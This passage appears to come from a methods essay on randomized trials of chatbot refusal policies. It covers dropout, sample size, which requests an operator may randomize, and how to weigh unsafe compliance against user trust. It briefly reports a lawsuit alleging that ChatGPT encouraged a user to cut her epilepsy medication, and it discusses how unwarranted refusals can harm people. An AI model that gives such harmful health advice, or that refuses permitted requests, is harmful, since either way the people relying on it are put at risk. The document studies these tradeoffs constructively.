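Suppose 1,000 users each get one refusal, half with a reason and half without. In each group, half the users are patient and would rate their trust at 5 out of 7 whether or not they got a reason. The other half are impatient and would rate it at 2 either way. All the patient users keep using the assistant, as do 60% of the impatient users who got a reason and 20% of those who didn't. Those who remain later get a second refusal and rate their trust. The average is 3.9 among users who got a reason the first time and 4.5 among those who didn't. The second average is higher only because the unexplained refusal drove away more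 of the users who would have given low ratings, so the difference isn't evidence that leaving out the reason builds trust.

If the researchers also ask the people who left, both groups average 3.5, and they can see from the log that giving reasons kept 100 more people. A trial should therefore compare people by the group they started in (an intention-to-treat analysis). Bastani and colleagues did this even for five class sessions that didn't use the assigned tutor, for reasons such as laptops arriving late.

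Researchers sometimes need to estimate the effect of a whole sequence of refusals, such as what would happen if every refusal gave a reason. If a coin flip decides whether each refusal gives one, they can make this estimate using only the people who happened to get a reason every time. Someone who met one refusal had a 1 in 2 chance of that, so they count twice, and someone who met three had a 1 in 8 chance, so they count eight times. This weighting restores people with many refusals to their proper share. But a nurse who met ten refusals had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of always getting a reason, and an estimate that depends on a handful of such people is too imprecise to be useful. For heavy users, it works better to assign each person one wording for the whole trial.

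### Dropout

In a trial of refusals, researchers should count it as a result when a participant stops using the chatbot, and as missing data only when a participant stops answering the survey. They should pay people to answer the survey whether or not they still use the chatbot, so that those who quit the chatbot are less likely to quit the survey too. Usage can be measured from logs, with a person who sends no messages recorded as zero usage.

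Dropout rates vary widely. Ischen and colleagues had complete answers from 246 of the 402 people they recruited, a loss of 39%, although those who stayed and those who left gave similar average ratings. Kirk and colleagues lost 11% over four weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) lost 28 of 183 people over 21 days, about 13% of the chatbot group and 17% of the control group. About 90% of those 28 left before the second weekly survey, so researchers need to focus their efforts to retain people on the early part of a trial.

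Dropout can also look like growing trust. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a six-week trial of a chatbot that coached people in physical activity, repeated use was associated with slightly better views of the chatbot. But 18 participants didn't finish. If they liked the chatbot least, average ratings could have risen without anyone changing their mind.

When more people drop out under one policy than another, researchers can calculate how much this could affect the result. Suppose 90% of the lenient group and 80% of the strict group answer the final survey. If strictness never makes anyone more likely to answer, a ninth of the lenient group's answers come from people who wouldn't have answered under the strict policy. Researchers can't tell which ninth, so they can compare the groups with the most trusting ninth of the lenient group's answers removed, then with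 the least trusting ninth removed instead, and report both results. If the lenient group shows more trust in both comparisons, dropout doesn't explain the difference.

### How many people a trial needs

For a comparison of two equal groups, the usual formula is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here n is the number of people in each group and d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations requires about 1,570 people per group. Trust had a standard deviation of about 1.2 in Ischen and colleagues' study, so that effect would be about 0.12 points on their seven-point scale.

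Many users never get a refusal. If only 20% do and the policy has no effect on the rest, the average effect falls from 0.1 to 0.02. Detecting an effect one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many people, or about 39,200 per group. A large chatbot company could study that many people through its logs, but surveying them for weeks would be very expensive.

To solve this, the operator can run both policies in the background on every request and record the first request on which they would respond differently. Both groups are treated the same until then, so the people who reach that point are comparable. Comparing only the people who received refusals would be a mistake, because a lenient policy refuses fewer people, and those it does refuse have probably asked for something worse. If 20% of users reach a request on which the policies differ, the operator needs about 7,850 users per group to find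 1,570, and only has to survey those.

This shortcut assumes that the policy affects only people who reach the point of difference. Replika's free users complained about a change that blocked none of their requests, so the assumption can fail. A smaller survey of people who never reached that point would be a sensible check.

Asking about trust before the trial also reduces the number of people needed. If the earlier ratings correlate at r with the final ones, adjusting for them multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². Ischen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between ratings a week apart, which would cut the sample from 1,570 people per group to about 660. Over several months the correlation would probably be lower, and at 0.5 the trial would still need about 1,180 per group.

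The sample must also be larger to allow for dropout. Starting again from 1,570, researchers who expect to lose 15% of participants have to recruit about 1,850 per group, and those who expect to lose 39% need about 2,570. Assigning teams instead of individuals also requires a larger sample, because colleagues resemble each other. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.05 between members' trust, the sample rises by 45%, from 1,570 to about 2,280.

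### Which requests an operator may randomize

To test different refusal rules for dangerous requests, an operator would have to answer some requests that it believes it should refuse. Business Standard reports that the parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their daughter to reduce her epilepsy medication before her death. OpenAI said the case involved an older version. Whatever the court decides, an experiment should not randomly assign whether a chatbot helps with a request like that.

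Adding unwarranted refusals can also do harm. If the chatbot refuses the carer's paracetamol question as part of an experiment, she may guess the dose. Users' consent doesn't settle the matter, because the risk may fall on someone like her father, who hasn't agreed to take part.

An operator can still randomize the wording of refusals for requests that every candidate policy refuses, provided that both versions include any crisis information the person needs. It can also randomize whether to refuse borderline requests on which informed reviewers disagree, if it would be willing to launch either policy. For low-stakes subjects such as recipes or language practice, it could even add a few unwarranted refusals, with consent and an explanation afterwards. Cheng and colleagues similarly chose relatively low-stakes conflicts to limit distress and told participants afterwards which kind of chatbot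 they had used.

An operator that has decided to remove unwarranted refusals is especially well placed to run a trial. When Anthropic cut its safeguards' blocks by about 55% with Fable 5.2, it could have given the new safeguards to a random half of users a few weeks early. Nobody would have met more refusals than before, and the comparison would have shown whether people resumed asking about subjects they had given up on. Early access would be hard to justify if there were any doubt about the new safeguards, so safety testing has to come first. The operator should also watch the logs during the trial and be ready to stop it.

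### Choosing between policies

A trial produces several results for each policy, and somebody has to decide how to combine them. The table shows invented results for three policies. Trust is the average after eight weeks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Trustworthiness is the share of sensitive requests the chatbot handled properly, by answering the safe ones and refusing the harmful ones.

| Policy | Unsafe compliance (%) | Trust | Trustworthiness |
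|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Moderate | 1 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Strict | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

If the operator sets a ceiling of 1% on unsafe compliance and picks the most trusted policy that meets it, the operator will reject the lenient policy and choose the moderate one. If the operator aims for calibrated trust instead, the strict policy is best, because its trust differs from its trustworthiness by only 0.01, compared with 0.08 for the moderate policy and 0.10 for the lenient one.

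A single weighted score, like the reward in the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym, can favour any of the three:

score = trust − w × unsafe compliance

The weight w sets how much trust the operator would give up to avoid unsafe compliance, whose rate enters the formula as a proportion (3% is 0.03). The lenient policy wins if w is below 5, the moderate one if it is between 5 and 30, and the strict one if it is above 30. A weighted score makes the tradeoff explicit and avoids treating 1.1% as completely different from 1%. But it lets a popular policy offset harm to third parties with the trust of users who weren't harmed. It is also hard to defend any particular exchange rate between a questionnaire answer and, say, working instructions for a poison.

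For severe harms, a ceiling is therefore the better starting point. It should apply to each kind of harm separately, since one average could hide a failure on biological weapons behind good results on petty fraud. It should also cover what people obtain over the whole trial, not only per request. If a chatbot wrongly answers 5% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries five times has a 23% chance of success. A policy that leads people to keep trying could therefore pass a test of single requests but exceed the ceiling over the whole trial. Requests involving severe harms are too rare in a trial to measure how often the chatbot wrongly answers them, so the operator would have to estimate that rate from safety tests and use the trial to learn how often people try again.

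The rule's second step, trust, needs changing because it rewards overtrust among the policies that pass. Using calibration alone would be no better. In the example, it picks a chatbot that mishandles 44% of sensitive requests, because users have correctly learned to expect little from it. A more sensible second step is to compare how much people safely did with each policy's help, counting the questions they stopped asking as losses. If a calibration check then shows that users overtrust the winning policy on some subject, the operator should correct that before launch, for example by having the chatbot tell users where it is unreliable.

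The operator should write down the ceiling, the outcomes and any weights before the trial begins, and preferably publish them. In the invented example, someone who had already seen the results could make any of the three policies win just by choosing w.
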